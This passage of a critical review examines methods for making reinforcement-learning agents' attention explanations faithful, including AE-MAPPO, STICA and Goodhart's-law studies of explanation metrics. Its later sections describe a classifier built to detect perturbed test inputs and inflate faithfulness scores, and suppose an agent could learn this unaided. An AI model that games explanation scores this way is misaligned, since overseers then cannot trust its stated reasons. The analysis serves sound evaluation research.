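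*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the mismatch by training separate models to output Shapley values for the agent's actions, its return or a prediction of the return. These values can be negative, and the agent doesn't need an attention layer. The models give exact values only if they learn their task perfectly, so they also need testing.

### Paying an agent for good explanations

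Fatehi and colleagues make explanation quality part of the agents' goal. Their system, AE-MAPPO, has one agent for each of three classes of service: urgent messages, high-speed data, and large numbers of simple devices. Six attention mechanisms weigh the state, including one for important measurements, one for patterns over time and one for interference between services. The explainability score E is a weighted sum:

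| Term | What it measures | Weight in E |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1 − H(α) / log d, where H is the entropy of the weights | 0.3 |
| Consistency | Average cosine between the weights in similar states | 0.3 |
| Faithfulness | Correlation between the weights and the size of the utility's gradient | 0.4 |

The utility U is a score for the whole network that combines service quality, efficient use of resources and fairness between users.

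These measures enter the training twice. A loss term for each one changes the attention weights directly, and the reward also includes E:

reward = U + w · E

With E in the reward, an agent can increase its reward by choosing actions that lead to easily explained states. Suppose w is 0.1. An allocation with a utility of 0.95 and an explainability of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.01, while one with a utility of 0.94 and an explainability of 0.9 gets 1.03. The agent learns to prefer the second allocation, although it serves the users slightly worse. Fatehi and colleagues report that AE-MAPPO reached 94.2% of the performance of an agent without explanations. They attribute the gap to cases where the constraints on attention prevented unusual allocations.

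In one example, the delay for urgent messages suddenly rose to 1.15 milliseconds, above the limit of 1 millisecond. One attention mechanism gave a weight of 0.89 to an overflowing buffer in the urgent service, another gave 0.76 to interference from high-speed data, and a third identified a pattern that recurred daily at about 14:20. Within 18 milliseconds, the system raised the urgent service's share of the spectrum from 30% to 55% and its share of power from 25% to 42%, mostly at the expense of high-speed data. The delay for urgent messages fell to 0.98 milliseconds, while the delay for high-speed data rose from 12 to 18 milliseconds, still within its limit of 30.

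Fatehi and colleagues write that solving such a problem took 0.8 minutes, compared with an average of 11.5 minutes for manual troubleshooting. That would be a substantial practical benefit, but it doesn't show that the full buffer caused the reallocation. They could have tested this by showing the agents a normal buffer, keeping the rest of the state the same, and checking whether the urgent service still got more spectrum.

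### What the faithfulness term measures

Fatehi and colleagues claim that the weights are faithful because the agents use them. This assumes the point in dispute, and their training method is evidence against it. If using the weights were enough, every attention layer would be faithful from the start, and the faithfulness term would have nothing to improve.

The term itself is

E_faith = correlation of α(s) with |∂U/∂s|

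The gradient ∂U/∂s measures how much the network's utility would change if the state changed slightly. With the allocation held fixed, the gradient depends on radio conditions and service targets, not on the agent's policy. For example, an agent might allocate spectrum by queue length alone, even though better channel quality raises the utility and queue length has no direct effect on it. Weights of 0.9 on channel quality and 0.1 on queue length would then get a perfect faithfulness score of +1, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which describe the agent much better, would get the worst score, −1.

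Their formulas nearly match this example. The formula for delay contains the data rate, the computing capacity and what appears to be the packet length, but not the queue length. By that formula, a full buffer has no direct effect on utility, so the faithfulness term would discourage the weight of 0.89 that they present as the correct diagnosis.

The term may be undefined in calm conditions. When every service meets its targets, the quality part of the utility stays at its maximum, and the efficiency and fairness formulas depend on the allocation, not the state. The gradient is then zero, and a correlation with a list of zeros is undefined.

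Letting the allocation respond to the state would bring the policy into the calculation:

dU/ds = ∂U/∂s + (∂U/∂a) · (da/ds)

Here a is the allocation, and da/ds is how the agent changes it when the state changes. The sum mixes the agent's response with the direct effect of the environment, so only da/ds is relevant to a faithful explanation of the action.

Fatehi and colleagues report an overall explainability of 89%, compared with 15% for MAPPO, a similar system without the attention mechanisms, but they don't report the three terms separately. These percentages are probably not values of the score E, because MAPPO has no attention weights from which to compute it. If the 89% were E, the faithfulness correlation would have to be at least 0.725, since perfect sparsity and consistency contribute only 0.6. As reported, the 89% doesn't show whether any of the three terms improved.

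*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) gives better evidence about sparsity. The study trained teams of agents with an added penalty on the entropy of their attention, then tested explanations with two fidelity scores, which measure how the agents' outputs change when the highlighted parts are removed and when only those parts are kept. Attention-based explanations consistently improved on both scores, even though the training didn't target fidelity. This is probably because concentrated attention removes most of the information from the other parts, and the training therefore changes the agents so that their weights describe them better. Explanations of the same agents from GraphMask, a separate method, improved little overall.

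### Limiting attention to estimated causes

STICA learns from small camera images in tasks such as driving to a green button among yellow buttons and moving obstacles. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, divides each image into five slots, ideally with one object in each. A separate learned vector represents the fixed background. The policy network is a transformer that takes the five slots and a decision token as input and computes the action from the decision token. A second transformer estimates the return in the same way.

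For each object k, a small network computes a causality score p_k between 0 and 1. In every attention layer, STICA multiplies the decision token's softmax weight on the object by p_k and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the following example, the numbers are invented:

| Token | Softmax weight | Causality score | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision token | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
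| Green button | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Obstacle | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Horizon | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Attention between two objects i and j is multiplied by p_i · p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j), so relevant objects mostly exchange information with other relevant objects. If every score is 0 or 1, an object with a score of 0 cannot affect the decision. If some scores are intermediate, it can affect the decision indirectly. For example, an obstacle with a score of 0.5 can receive information from an object with a score of 0 and pass it on to the decision token.

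A score near zero can therefore be good evidence that an object has little influence, but a high score only shows that the object could influence the decision. The network learns these scores with the rest of the policy because they help it earn reward, not from interventions or labelled causes. For the decision token, multiplying a weight by p_k and rescaling is equivalent to adding ln p_k to the object's attention score before softmax. The mechanism is in effect an ordinary attention layer with a learned penalty for some objects. Nishimoto and Matsubara acknowledge that they use "causality" to mean dependency between tokens, not causal inference.

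STICA matched or beat four other agents on seven of eight tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems, with each result averaged over three runs. On the easiest task, DreamerV3, a leading agent that doesn't separate objects, did much better (19.1 against 13.6). Nishimoto and Matsubara tested which components helped by removing them on two of the button tasks. The return fell substantially without causal attention and modestly without the separate background. Without the transformers for the policy and the return, an agent that divided the image into objects did only marginally better than a similar agent that didn't.

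This shows that the causality scores help the agent learn, but not that they identify causes correctly. Removing causal attention also removes a small network and another way to suppress tokens. A fairer comparison would keep both and replace the fixed rule for which tokens may influence each other with a learned one.

Removing parts of the system also changed where the networks attended. In the full system, the network that estimates the return attended almost only to the target, while the policy network also gave some attention to other objects. When an image contained only three objects, the spare slots held parts of the horizon, and the policy network ignored them. Without causal attention, the policy network attended to the horizon too, and without the separate background, it attended to much of the scene.

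Nishimoto and Matsubara judge these pictures by whether attention falls on objects that matter for the task, so the pictures are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The scattered attention of the weaker agents may have been just as faithful, because a picture showing attention on the horizon is accurate if the agent was reacting to the horizon. STICA's slots would make faithfulness easy to test. A researcher could remove one object's token, or change the position of a yellow button, and see whether the action changes as expected from the weights.

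### When the score becomes the target

Training on an explanation score may also make the score less reliable. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise it. A score may track explanation quality well among systems that were not trained to score highly, but stop tracking it among systems that were.

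Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a text classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be raised without making its explanations more faithful. Computing these scores requires running the classifier on texts with words removed. Such texts look different from normal ones, so a second network can learn to recognise them. The system then reports zero confidence in the original answer when the highlighted words are missing, full confidence when only those words remain, and the classifier's usual answer on normal texts.

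For attention-based explanations of film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's accuracy and its explanations of normal reviews stayed the same. Even when the explanations were randomly chosen words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 of the best unmodified method. Hsia and colleagues built this system on purpose, but an agent trained on a similar score could develop the same behaviour by itself. If the score involves setting inputs to zero, and zeros never occur in real traffic, the agent can learn a separate response to zeros that raises its score without changing how it drives.

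Gains also depend on the measure in less extreme cases. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained image classifiers to keep their explanations stable when images are geometrically transformed. In one model, stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 percentage points. The explanations also located the object in the image better, most clearly with the explanation method used in training. With a gradient-based method, the gains were only partial.

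### An independent check

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) proposes a suitable design for language models. The researchers train a model on one faithfulness measure, i, and calculate the change in another, j, that they kept out of training:

δ(i, j) = score on j after training − score on j before training

A traffic agent's attention weights should be checked with an intervention test that isn't used in training, on scenarios the agent didn't meet in training. Sun and colleagues' perturbation test comes closest to this. Fatehi and colleagues would need to use such a test instead of the utility gradient, and to report results for agents trained without each of the three terms in turn.

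Training can raise the correlation between the weights and the inputs' real effects by moving the weights closer to the effects or the effects closer to the weights. Both make the explanation more faithful, but only the second changes how the agent behaves. Reporting the effects before and after training, as well as the correlation, would show which happened. If the weights changed a lot but the effects and the correlation did not, the later layers probably compensated for the gate.

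Sun and colleagues' method also needs a comparison with a false target. They could train the same gate, with the same λ and several random seeds, on Shapley values shuffled among the state dimensions. If the correlation again rose to about 0.31, the improvement would come from adding a penalty of this kind rather than from the Shapley values.
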